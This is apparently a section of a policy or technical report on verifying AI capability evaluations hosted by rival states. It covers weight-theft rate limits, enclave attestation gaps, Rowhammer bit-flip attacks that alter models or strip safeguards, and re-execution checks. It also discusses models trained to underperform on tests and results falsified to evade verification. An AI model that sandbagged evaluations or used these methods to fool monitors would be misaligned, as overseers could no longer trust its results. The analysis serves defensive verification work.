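| Outgoing rate | Time for the weights | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
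| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | Under a millionth of a second |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 1 kilobit per second | About 250 years | A quarter of a second |

At 1 megabit per second, the middle row, copying the weights would take about 93 days, which happens to be how far the best open-weight model trailed in December 2026. If that gap held, a thief would finish at about the time an equally good model became free to download. A rate limit only has to make theft take longer than the model stays ahead. If the lead in some capability is six months, the rate would have to be about half as high.

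These times apply only to weights that have to leave through the link. If the thief already has the encrypted file, the limit helps little, as the key column shows.

### Why limits on outgoing data don't stop the host

Security planners usually assume that the thief is an outsider who has broken into an AI company's servers over the network. The company can slow the theft by restricting outgoing data, but it can't cut the connection because the servers must send answers to customers. A compromised server could hide pieces of the weights in those answers by making small changes in wording.

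*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for this. A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. An honest server that reruns a prompt with the same model and seed should nearly always pick the same tokens. The company logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate trusted server rechecks a random sample.

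Some mismatches occur even when nobody is stealing the weights, because GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the rounding differences occasionally change which token is chosen. The checking server therefore estimates how likely a legitimate run is to produce each token, and accepts those above a threshold. If it would accept any token in a set *A*ₜ at position *t*, a thief can send at most log₂|*A*ₜ| bits there without raising an alarm, which is zero bits if one token is acceptable and one bit if two are. Adding this up over all positions gives an upper limit on the undetected leak, however the thief encodes the data.

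Rinberg and colleagues refined the check by also looking at each token's rank by the probability the model gives it. They classify tokens as safe, suspicious or dangerous, where a dangerous token is both unlikely under the seed and low in the ranking. They tested four open-weight models on 500 prompts from real chats, with answers of up to 500 tokens.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four, the thief could use less than 0.5% of the capacity the answers would otherwise offer, which would slow the leak by a factor of at least 200. At 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days to leak instead of about one, which is longer than the current three-month lead. The paper's abstract gives the false-positive rate as under 10⁻², but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, which is a hundred times lower. Anyone who plans to use the check on millions of answers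 needs to know which is right.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest way to turn those scores into an alarm, which is to raise it at the first dangerous token. The rule flagged nearly every innocent stream of 250 answers. It also missed every leak by an attacker who didn't know the seed, because that attacker used only high-ranking tokens. The 2025 paper had deliberately left open how to combine scores over time, so the failure of this one rule doesn't refute the ceiling.

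Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead accumulate evidence across answers, giving more weight to mismatches that rounding is unlikely to explain. Their test caught the attacker without the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, with no false alarms. An attacker who knew the seed could still avoid detection by leaking slowly. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a leak of 0.0304 bits per token went undetected for 250 answers. At that rate, copying a trillion-parameter model would take about 260 trillion tokens, but copying a 256-bit key would take only about 8,400, or roughly 30 answers as long as those in the experiment.

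A host state doesn't need to send the weights through the monitored connection. It can save the encrypted file as it arrives, extract the key from its own machine and carry both out on a drive. Rinberg and colleagues exclude attackers with unrestricted physical access, and they assume a trustworthy checking server, accurate logs and a random sample that the attacker can't predict. The host could interfere with all three if they were in its building.

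Limits on outgoing data are still worth having against outside hackers. They are also worth having under joint custody, if the two states guard the doors as well. The limits can be far tighter than at an AI company because only a signed score needs to leave, and a 1,000-byte statement takes 8 seconds to send at 1 kilobit per second. But the same limit would do little to protect the evaluating state's questions, because 500 prompts of 1,000 bytes each could leave in 67 minutes.

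### One copy is enough

The model owner has to protect the key in every evaluation, because the host needs to obtain it only once to copy the weights. Suppose a host has a 5% chance of obtaining the key in each evaluation, and the model goes through ten. If the chances are independent, the host has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of getting the weights. Repeating a test normally makes everyone more confident in the result, but it also gives the host more chances to steal the model. Small updates to the model don't help much, because a copy of last month's version is nearly as good.

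Once the host state has copied the weights, the owner can't undo the loss. The owner can replace a stolen encryption key, but the stolen key will still decrypt any file already encrypted with it. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model. The full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Meta couldn't recall them. A state would be more likely to keep its copy secret, but if it later promised to delete the weights, the owner couldn't verify that it had deleted every copy.

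The danger from a stolen model fades more slowly than its competitive advantage. A model that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon can still do so after better models have appeared. The thief can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. Hurel and colleagues list this risk for anyone who can modify a model's internals.

Even if the host copies the weights, the evaluation can finish normally, with a true score and a valid signature. Unless the owner learns of the theft some other way, it has no reason to stop sending models. The owner therefore has to decide before the key is released whether it could accept the host having a copy.

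## Assess what falsifying the result would take

A false result helps a host only if somebody believes it. How hard it is to convince them depends on whose model the host is testing and which way the result is wrong, because other people may already know the truth.

### Who gains from a wrong result

The most obvious case is a false pass for the host's own model. Suppose A hosts the evaluation and its new model is over the limit. A false pass lets A use and sell the model while B continues to observe the agreement. A knows the true result because it can test its own model at home, but B doesn't know it and has no particular reason to investigate a reassuring one. However, A has to keep the lie hidden for as long as it uses the model. Any engineer who has seen the real score could reveal it, and if A sells access, B can become a customer and run its own tests.

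When B hosts, it may want a false fail for A's model. A would then have to delay or withdraw a competitive product, and would look like a state that breaks its agreements. A's engineers can run their own tests, so they will suspect B as soon as they hear the result. Their protest will be weak evidence, because a state whose model had really failed would protest too. B has to persuade only third states and its own public, and perhaps only briefly, because a dispute that kept A's model off the market for three months could use up the model's whole lead over the best open-weight model.

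A host's reasons for wanting a false pass for a rival's model are less clear. B's leaders might want to save an agreement that a breach would end. A host that has already copied the weights might want A to pass so that A brings its next model to the same building. A third state acting as host might falsify a pass under pressure from A. If B is the only state that relies on the result, it has no reason to falsify it, because it can privately ignore a fail. Falsifying makes sense only when other signatories, or B's own legislature, will see the score. The host knows the real score and A probably does too, but neither has a reason to reveal it, so nobody is likely to warn the deceived states.

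### A checklist for the reviewer

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, name three main difficulties for countries that want to evaluate each other's models: testing the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and making the tests effective. They propose enclaves for the security problem but warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. A host can interfere at six points in a run, and attestation covers some of them better than others, so a reviewer needs a more detailed list.

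| What must be true | How a state could interfere | Does attestation cover it? | What has to stay consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right model was loaded | Submit a weaker version, or one trained to hold back in tests | It shows which file ran, but not whether A uses that file elsewhere | The tested model and the one in A's data centres |
| The agreed questions were asked | Learn them in advance, or write unfair ones | It shows which questions ran, but not who had seen them | Scores on old and new questions |
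| Tools, time and settings were as agreed | Slow the machine, or feed the model's tools false data | Only for what runs inside the enclave | Answer lengths, timings and tool logs |
| The computation was undisturbed | Change the model in memory after the start | Mostly not, because it describes the machine at startup | The model's performance on ordinary tasks |
| Grading was correct | Bias the scoring code, the grading model or the human graders | Only for graders inside the enclave, and only if both sides can read the code | Marks that other graders give the same answers |
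| The verdict signed was the verdict reached | Forge the signature, or discard unwelcome runs | Yes against a changed score, unless the host has an attestation key; no against discarded runs | The score and the number of starts |

A can submit the wrong model whichever state hosts the evaluation, because A prepares the file in its own laboratory. To address this, Scher and Thiergart propose checking that the code and weights in the enclave match those A deploys or trains. The check has to cover more than the main weights file, because developers often add adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour, and a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions. If the agreement records only the hash of the main weights, A could test the model with one adapter and deploy it with another.

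The settings can also change a score without anyone cheating, as they did in the Cambridge prototype. If answers have a time limit, the host could shorten them by slowing the machine, because it controls the power, cooling and workload. At the speeds that Schnabl and colleagues measured, a model with one minute per answer could write about 110 tokens on the enclave's processors and about 12,000 on a GPU. A limit counted in tokens would avoid this problem.

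Tools create a similar problem. If the model can search a database or run code on a machine outside the enclave, the host can send back false or useless results, which may make the model fail at a task it could otherwise do. The attestation would still be valid, because the enclave would still have run the program both sides approved.

Multiple-choice questions are simple to grade, but a test of whether a model can guide someone through making a biological weapon probably needs written answers, which a second model or a human expert has to judge. A second model needs its own hash and can be disturbed in the same ways as the first. Human experts work outside the enclave, so the attestation doesn't cover them, and a few generous or harsh marks on borderline answers could decide the result.

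Secret scoring code is also hard to check. The blacked-out code that Trask and colleagues would allow can mark a harmless answer as dangerous, even though it can't send data out of the enclave. If B hosts and wants a false fail, biasing the scoring code would be much easier than using an interposer.

### Leaked questions

A state that knows the questions in advance can train its model to get them wrong. Suppose the model would normally answer a share *p* of them correctly, and that A has learned a share *f* of the questions and trained the model to fail all of those. If the training doesn't affect the other questions, the score becomes

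*R* = (1 − *f*)*p*.

To bring the score down from its normal level *p* to a limit *L*, A needs to know a fraction *f* = 1 − *L*/*p* of the questions. If the model would normally score 60% and the limit is 40%, knowing a third of the questions is enough.

When A hosts, it can try to get the questions by the same methods a host would use to get the weights. If A has to commit to the hash of its weights before B sends anything, questions that leak during the run come too late to help A in that run. They would still help A if B reused them in the next evaluation, or if A could stop the run, announce a technical problem and submit a "corrected" model a week later.

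B could look for signs of this by comparing the model's scores on old and new questions of equal difficulty. In the example above, the model would score 0% on the leaked questions and 60% on the rest. A could make the difference less obvious by having the model miss only some of the leaked questions, but A would then need to know more of them to have the same effect. B can make the comparison only if the program reports scores for the two groups separately. The protocol described earlier releases only an aggregate result, which protects the questions and the model but would also hide the difference.

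B can also misuse its own secret questions. It could put most of a dangerous procedure into a question, ask the model for the easy final step, and count the answer as evidence of a dangerous capability. A would see the hash of the question file but not the hints inside it. The attestation would still correctly confirm that the model received B's questions.

### Runs that stop before the result

A host can also repeat an unaltered test until it gets the result it wants. It stops each run with an unwelcome score before the other side sees it, claims it crashed and starts again. The final score and all the signatures are genuine.

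Crashing the program to get another run works best for models close to the limit. Suppose the program draws 500 random questions from a large bank in each run, the model would answer 54.5% of the whole bank correctly, and the model passes if it scores 50% or less. A single run then has about a 2.4% chance of producing a pass. Over 30 runs, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.976³⁰, or about 52%. If the model would answer 60% of the bank correctly, the chance in a single run is only a few in a million, so no plausible number of crashes would make a pass likely. If the program uses the same questions and the same random seed every time, the scores hardly vary and trying again gains little.

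The host also has to learn the score before the other side does. That is easy if the enclave gives the host an unencrypted result to pass on, and harder if the enclave encrypts the result for B. A host that has obtained the questions can also run the test on its own machines and estimate the score in advance, at least if it owns the model.

In the protocol described earlier, B would notice the restarts. Each new enclave generates new keys, so B has to verify a new attestation and resend its questions, and a host that wanted 30 tries would have to ask B 30 times. To avoid asking, the host would have to roll the machine back to just after the questions arrived, which is one of the attacks the Cambridge design is meant to resist.

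Other designs may be weaker here. In *ManaTEE*, Sun and Choi describe TikTok's open-source system for evaluating models inside enclaves, and list cherry-picked results among the problems it should solve. The enclave signs hashes of the model and the test script together with a nonce, a value meant to show that the result is new. However, they write that the nonce field in the attestation represents a hash of the model. That hash is the same in every run of the same model, so it can't distinguish one run from another. Even a truly random nonce would only identify the run that produced the result, and wouldn't show how many other runs took place.

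Sometimes the host can get what it wants by preventing any result. If the agreement treats a missing result as neutral, A can host the test and cut the power to keep its own model from failing. If the agreement treats a missing result as a fail, B can do the same as host to make A's model fail. It would make more sense to count an unexplained abort against the host, since it controls the power supply.

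### Changing the model while it runs

NVIDIA describes the attestation exchange as "typically a one-time startup event", after which the model runs without further checks. If somebody later alters the model in memory, the attestation remains valid, and the final signature still contains the hash of the weights that were loaded.

The security firm Eclypsium and NVIDIA published a study of this problem on 29 October 2026. Garland (2026), in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, presents it as a demonstration that compromised infrastructure can affect a model's reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it. The study uses the term "integrity gap" for the difference between the model somebody loaded and the model that is answering, as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure and turn chatbots* (2026). According to Geller (2026), in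 *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, an attacker could exploit the gap through any of several layers, including the operating system, firmware, memory controllers and management processors. On an ordinary server, a host state controls all of these.

*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that researchers remotely altered the weights of a model on an NVIDIA platform, raising its estimate of the chance that China would invade Taiwan. They also got an altered model to tell a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Such an attack takes less than a minute, and the user sees no sign of it. NVIDIA replied that strong protection of memory access blocks this route.

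An enclave is meant to provide that protection, and neither demonstration is known to have involved one. The study therefore shows what a host could do to a model after breaking the enclave, or on a machine that never had one. What matters most for an evaluation is that the changes can be selective. A model that answers most questions normally but fails at the dangerous ones would be much more convincing than one that is obviously broken.

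Outsiders can't yet fully check how well NVIDIA's protected mode closes the gap. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) speculates about how some components work because experiments couldn't reach them.

### What flipped bits do to a model

Researchers have also changed models by disturbing the memory itself, using a technique called Rowhammer. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge. If a program reads one row of the chip rapidly and repeatedly, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows until a bit there flips from 0 to 1 or back.

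*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first such bit flips on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000. The attack produced only eight flips across the four sections of memory it targeted, but one was enough to ruin a model. The five image-recognition models tested store each weight in 16 bits, five of which, called the exponent, set the size of the number. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a typical small weight from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655.

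In the worst of 50 attempts per model, which took about 30 minutes, one such flip cut average accuracy from 71.3% to 0.08%. Eight attempts usually produced nearly the full effect. Flips in less important bits of a weight changed accuracy by at most a few hundredths of a percentage point, so the location of a flip matters far more than the number of flips.

The experiment required the card's error-correcting code (ECC) to be off. ECC stores extra bits so that the card can repair a single flip and detect two in the same small block of data. NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that it isn't enough. With ECC on, the attack could still crash an NVIDIA A6000 about once an hour and take over the system that ran it. With ECC off, it produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards (the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000),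 compared with 16 in GPUHammer. The paper counts flips and system takeovers, and cites GPUHammer for lost model accuracy.

Neither experiment attacked an enclave. The A6000 and its smaller relatives are workstation cards without NVIDIA's protected mode. GPUHammer found no flips on the A100, a data-centre GPU with a different kind of memory, but warns that the A100's built-in error correction may have hidden some. It also points out that the protected mode gives the whole GPU to one user, which stops the attack because the attacker must run a program on the same card as the victim. A host state doesn't depend on sharing the card, but these experiments don't show what it could do with physical access.

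Encryption limits what a host can achieve by flipping bits in an enclave's main memory. One flipped bit in an encrypted 16-byte block usually scrambles the whole block when the chip decrypts it. The host could damage 16 one-byte weights this way, but it couldn't choose their new values.

A convincing false pass needs flips that remove one ability and leave the rest alone. Random damage that makes a model unable to answer anything would keep its score below a ceiling on dangerous capabilities, but the model would also fail at arithmetic and ordinary conversation. B would expect a new model to do well at both, so a few ordinary questions in the test would expose the damage.

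Some attacks choose their bit flips carefully. *SBFA* (2025) reports that a single well-chosen flip can break a language model, even one with compressed weights. *TFL* (2026) describes a targeted attack that uses at most 50 flips, all in the model's last layer in its main result. Its researchers mapped about 5.5 million bits that they could flip in ordinary memory modules, then positioned the model's weights so that the bits they wanted to flip were among them. They had chosen those bits in advance, which generally requires a copy of the weights. A already has a copy of its own model's weights, but B would have to steal one before it could plan such an attack, so copying a model can be a step towards falsifying its result.

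It is harder to use bit flips to produce a false fail on a capability test, because damaging a model doesn't give it dangerous biological knowledge it lacks. But an agreement might also require a model to refuse dangerous requests, and flips could help B fake a failure on that test. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) lists PrisonBreak, a 2025 attack that used flips in GPU memory to remove language models' safeguards. If B did this to A's model during a refusal test, the model would answer questions it normally rejects and would appear to breach the agreement.

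### One bit and the record behind it

The difficulty of falsifying a result depends on how many other facts the false result has to agree with. A verdict of "within the limit" or "over the limit" is a single bit, while even the key to the weights has 256. That doesn't mean falsifying the verdict is easier than copying the weights, because the number of bits only measures how much data a thief has to move.

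In the protocol described earlier, B has little evidence that could contradict a false verdict. It receives a score and three hashes, and any score below the limit is compatible with those hashes. If A has an attestation key, it can make up a believable score and sign it. B might compare the score with results from A's earlier models or from public tests, but A can allow for both when it chooses the score. The one-bit argument is therefore largely right for this protocol.

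The parties could ask for a long record, such as every answer the model gave, but length alone wouldn't help much. A could have an older, weaker model answer all the questions on an ordinary machine, then sign the transcript as the new model's work. The transcript would be fluent, complete and consistent with its low score, because a real model had written it. Someone would discover the substitution only by putting some of the same questions to the new model and getting different answers.

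This kind of check, called re-execution, makes a record hard to fake. If A has committed to the new model's weights, a transcript passes only if those weights produce it under the agreed settings, and such a transcript gives the true score. A stolen attestation key is then of little use to a host that wants a false result. Flipping bits doesn't help either, because an undisturbed copy of the model would give different answers.

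Re-execution does not detect methods that produce a genuine transcript. A can submit a weaker model or one trained to underperform, or train its model on leaked questions. B can write unfair questions or biased scoring code. These methods mostly depend on owning the model or writing the test, and a state can use several of them without hosting the evaluation.

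## Estimate how likely each attack is to be noticed

Rechecking the recorded answers can expose a falsified result even months later, but not theft, because copying the weights doesn't change the answers. Theft is therefore harder to notice than falsification, but only if someone keeps a record and checks it. In the protocol described earlier, the enclave signs one score and then erases its memory, so nobody could recheck the score and falsification would be about as hard to notice as theft.

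### How a theft might come to light

The host has to open the machine to fit an interposer, which may break a seal or show up on a camera. Cankaya considers seals a helpful extra layer but doubts that they will give full assurance against a highly capable state any time soon, if ever (*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that two rival states could both trust, but according to the paper, they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

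A host can also buy the same server and seals and practise in private until it can open the server without leaving a trace. A broken seal is ambiguous evidence, since a technician replacing a fan may break it too. A host that obtains attestation keys from the chip maker doesn't have to open the server at all.

Intelligence services may do better at detecting a theft, because it needs engineers to carry it out and more people to run the stolen model, and any of them might talk. There is no public basis for estimating how often this would happen. An owner that learned of a theft from a spy might have to keep quiet to protect the spy. Intelligence can also be wrong. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons programmes as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical signs.

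The owner might also recognise its own model in something the thief releases. The most reliable method is to compare the two sets of weights directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents a test of whether two models started training from independent random values. Under some assumptions about how the models were trained, the test gives an exact p-value, the probability that unrelated models would resemble each other at least as strongly. The test still works after a good deal of further training.

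However, the owner needs the suspected copy's weights to check for a match. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) used patterns in the weights to allege that Pangu Pro MoE, a Huawei model, came from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Both companies had published their models' weights, but a state with a stolen model would be very unlikely to do so.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, describe a test that only requires querying the suspect model. Language models memorize recent training examples better than early ones, so the test measures whether the suspect model predicts examples from near the end of the owner's training run better than earlier ones. An unrelated model should not, because developers usually shuffle their training data. They tried the test on more than 40 modified versions of open models, and in all but six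 cases the p-value was at most about one in 100 million.

Another version of the method works on text alone, sometimes on as little as a few hundred tokens, but the owner has to repeat the last part of its training run several times on reshuffled data. This version might expose a stolen model that writes propaganda on social media. It would be little use if an intelligence agency used the model to look for software flaws and the owner never saw the output.

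Similar behaviour is weaker evidence, because Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its actual derivative. A thief can also disguise its copy. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) lists further training, removing some weights, and compressing or reordering weights as common changes that can hide a model's origin while preserving its main abilities. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery, Contente and colleagues completely bypassed ten recent schemes for proving ownership while keeping the models useful.

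Even a convincing match doesn't show where the leak happened, so the host can say that somebody stole the weights from the owner's offices. A careful host that uses its copy only in secret therefore has a good chance of never being found out, though nobody knows how large that chance is.

### Why honest reruns differ

Re-running the computation can expose a false answer, but two honest runs often differ too because of the rounding differences described earlier. With four digits of precision, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001.

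The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of prompts it processes at once). A different order can change a token, most likely where two candidates are almost tied, and that can change the rest of the answer.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that gave one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times. Although the model always chose the most probable token, it produced 80 different answers. In honest reruns of four models, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found that only 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens differed, but 41% to 87% of complete answers contained at least one difference. A mismatch between two answers therefore doesn't alone prove that the host falsified the result.

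### DiFR: measuring the size of a mismatch

Karvonen and colleagues measure the size of each difference. Their main method, Token-DiFR, requires the host to generate its answers with a known seed. The checker runs the question and the recorded answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which is often three to five times as fast as generating the answer again. Because the checker follows the recorded answer token by token, an early difference doesn't affect later comparisons.

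At each position, the model gives every possible token *i* a score ℓᵢ, and the seed fixes a random number *g*ᵢ for it. The model should choose the token with the highest value of ℓᵢ + *T*·*g*ᵢ, where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. If the checker's copy would choose token *h* and the record contains token *r*, the checker computes

δ = (ℓₕ + *T*·*g*ₕ) − (ℓᵣ + *T*·*g*ᵣ).

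When the tokens match, δ is zero. Rounding occasionally causes a small δ, while a different model causes larger ones more often. The checker caps extreme values, averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with the average from known honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, collecting about a million tokens for each setup. Over 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. When they replaced a model with a version compressed to 4 bits per weight, Token-DiFR distinguished the two almost perfectly within 300 tokens (AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). An older, weaker model should differ from the committed one much more than a compressed copy does, so the same test should detect it sooner.

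Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For the largest model, the method could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the checker's GPU setup matched the host's, but not when the honest runs used for comparison came from a mixture of GPU setups.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed snapshots of the numbers inside the model and needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit version. But it can't detect whether the model wrote the text, because A could write wrong answers by hand, run the real model over them and submit correct snapshots. An evaluation therefore needs the token method, whether or not it also uses the snapshots.

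Tampering can be hard to detect on multiple-choice tests, because each answer may be a single token. A changed answer stands out if the model strongly preferred the original, but looks like a rounding error if the two options were nearly tied. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found that honest reruns disagreed on roughly 10% to 40% of the closest ties, and on fewer than 0.1% of tokens with the widest margins. A could try to change only nearly tied answers, but the model might not have enough of them among its correct answers.

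### Replaying every bit

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tries to eliminate the differences instead of tolerating them. The experiments ran unmodified, widely used software on rented NVIDIA GPUs. Repeated runs gave identical results, down to the last bit, whenever five things stayed the same:

- the model of chip
- the exact weights, in the format the host used
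- the way the host divided the work among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size normally changes during a run, and recording it takes one number per step. Different cards of the same model gave the same results.

The exceptions came from atomic additions, in which parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found these only in certain routines for compressed weights, and the parties can ban those routines.

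The checker doesn't always need the same type of chip. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates, on an ordinary processor, every rounding step of four types of NVIDIA GPU. In the most complex part of Qwen3-4B, a small model, it matched all 71 million intermediate values compared. But the program doesn't yet cover the mixture-of-experts design that most leading models use. Some newer chips can also use secret NVIDIA routines that the program doesn't reproduce when the text is shorter than about 250 tokens, as many test questions are. In these cases, the checker would need the same type of GPU.

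However, none of the setups measured in *Signed but Steerable* (2026) was bit-reproducible. Some outputs varied with batch size or hardware, which are both on the list of things to record. In one compressed format, outputs also varied with the other inputs in the batch, so the host would have to record whole batches for a format like that. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that 16 of 20 repeated GPU runs matched token for token, although the model and input were fixed. If the replay study is right, an atomic addition or an unrecorded condition caused the mismatches in the other four. The parties should test their own setup before they rely on exact matches.

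They can also choose software that gives the same answer at any batch size. One published version runs about 20% slower, according to Cankaya. That might be a problem for a company with millions of customers, but it hardly matters in a test of 500 questions.

Tests in which the model uses tools are harder to rerun as a whole, because a search result or an error message may differ the second time. Accepting a rerun that only resembles the original can miss errors. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) describes a recorded answer that reversed the order and dates of two Civil War battles. The automatic comparison still scored it as very close to the correct version because both texts were about the same subject. It would be safer to record every tool reply and replay each of the model's steps with the recorded replies as input.

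### How many answers to recheck

Suppose a share *p* of the recorded answers is false and the checker picks *n* of them at random. Each pick misses the false answers with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of finding at least one is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose a test has 500 questions, and a model passes if it solves fewer than 20%, which means at most 99. A's model really solves 125. To fake a pass, A has to change at least 26 results from solved to unsolved, so *p* is 26/500, or 5.2%. The formula gives a 93.1% chance of detection with 50 rechecks and 98.6% with 80. These figures are slightly too low, because the formula allows the checker to pick the same question twice. Without repeats, the chances are 94.0% and 99.1%.

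B can improve its chance of noticing cheating by drawing its sample only from the 401 questions that A recorded as unsolved, because A has no reason to record an unsolved question as solved.

| Answers rechecked | Chance of picking a false one, from all 500 | From the 401 recorded as unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 49% |
| 20 | 66% | 75% |
| 50 | 94% | 97% |
| 80 | 99.1% | 99.8% |

False fails are easier to find. If A's model really solves 75 questions, B has to fake 25 more to bring it up to 100. A quarter of the 100 answers recorded as solved would then be false, so rechecking 10 of the 100 would find at least one false answer about 95% of the time.

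Such a small number of checks is enough because the host has to change many answers to change the verdict. According to Cankaya's working paper, an inspector needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of catching an operator that misreports only one record in a thousand. Cheating in an evaluation is also hard to catch when the true score is close to the limit. If A's model solves 105 questions, A has to change only six, and 50 rechecks drawn from all 500 have a 47% chance of finding one. But a model that solves 105 is hardly more dangerous than one that solves 99.

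For a short test, the parties could recheck every item. Cankaya estimates the computing needed to replay a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, with 6,000 tokens of question and answer per item. He multiplies this by at least ten to account for imitating the GPU's rounding. At that rate, one server processor could recheck 50 items in about 10 hours and all 500 in a little over four days. Sampling saves more computing on long tasks with tools, where a single item may run to millions of tokens.

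All these percentages assume that the host commits to its answers before anyone draws the sample, that the rechecks run on hardware outside the host's control, and that honest reruns reproduce the recorded answers.

If A learned the sample first, it could answer those questions honestly and falsify the rest. Cryptographic methods for checking AI outputs use the same order. In both *Seal, Then Sample* and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator commits to the computation and then must open or prove randomly chosen parts of it. A must also be unable to avoid a check by losing a record. Cankaya's scheme counts a missing record as a failed check.

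Poor reproducibility makes rechecks more likely to miss false answers and to raise false alarms. If a recheck detects a false answer only half the time, 50 rechecks catch the false pass in the example about 74% of the time instead of 94%. If rechecks wrongly fail one honest answer in a hundred, 50 rechecks will produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time.

### What a caught host has to lose

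Whether a 94% chance of detection is enough depends on what happens afterwards. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, introduced the covert adversary, a party that will cheat if it expects to get away with it. They thought this described many political and diplomatic settings. Their definition allows cheating to succeed sometimes. If a method of cheating would work with probability *s*, the protocol has to catch it with probability at least ε*s*, where ε is the deterrence factor.

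Cankaya turns this into a condition for states: the probability of detection times the cost of being caught must exceed the expected gain. Writing *q* for the probability, *L* for the penalty and *G* for the gain, cheating doesn't pay when

*qL* > *G*.

At a 94% detection rate, the penalty for a false result has to exceed about 1.06 times the gain to deter it. Nobody has measured how often a theft of weights would be detected. If the detection rate were 2%, the penalty for theft would have to exceed 50 times the gain.

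The difference may be larger, because a host caught copying the weights still has them. Aumann and Lindell compare weaker forms of their definition to letting a bank robber keep the money after being caught. A host that fakes a pass usually loses what it gained, since the parties can cancel the result. If *q* is the probability of detection, *L* the penalty and *G* the gain, that host expects to lose by cheating when *qL* > (1 − *q*)*G*. At 94% detection, a penalty of about 6% of the gain is enough. A false fail is harder to undo than a false pass but easier than theft, because the owner may have lost months of sales before anyone corrects the score.

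The penalty is the least developed part of this calculation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, covers detection but leaves open what response would deter a violation. Between the United States and China, the strongest realistic response may be to end the agreement. If the host would lose five times as much from that as it could gain from the weights, the threat would deter theft only if the chance of discovery were above 20%. Guards and joint inspections might make discovery that likely, but waiting for the stolen model to turn up probably wouldn't.

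### When a recheck fails

A recheck can fail because the host cheated, a stray particle flipped a bit, or the checking software has a bug, and the failure alone doesn't show which. According to Cankaya, deterrence weakens if a host can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, but the agreement soon collapses if the other side treats every bug as a violation. If the parties excuse half of all detected false passes as faults, the chance of punishment drops from 94% to 47%, and the penalty has to exceed 2.1 times the gain, instead of 1.06 times, to deter cheating.

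The direction of the errors can help distinguish tampering from hardware faults. A fault is much more likely to spoil a correct answer than to correct a wrong one. If the host recorded several questions as solved and the model can't solve them again, the host probably faked a fail. If the host recorded questions as missed and the model later solves them, the cause is harder to tell, because faulty memory can make a model miss questions just as a dishonest host can. A host can therefore deny a faked pass more easily than a faked fail.

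The parties can correct the score without settling who is to blame, by rerunning all 500 questions and using the new result. They need to know the cause only if they want to impose the penalty. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which faults happen by accident, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that has to end in a finding of error or malice. The checking side can abuse this process too, by faking mismatches to learn more about the model, so the working paper also proposes a limit on how many faults the parties will tolerate.

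A dispute is especially hard to settle when only the model's owner can find out the truth. Suppose B hosts the evaluation and falsely reports that A's model failed. A's own tests will show that B lied, but A's protest is weak evidence to other states. They can't run DiFR or an exact replay without the weights, which A doesn't want to give them.

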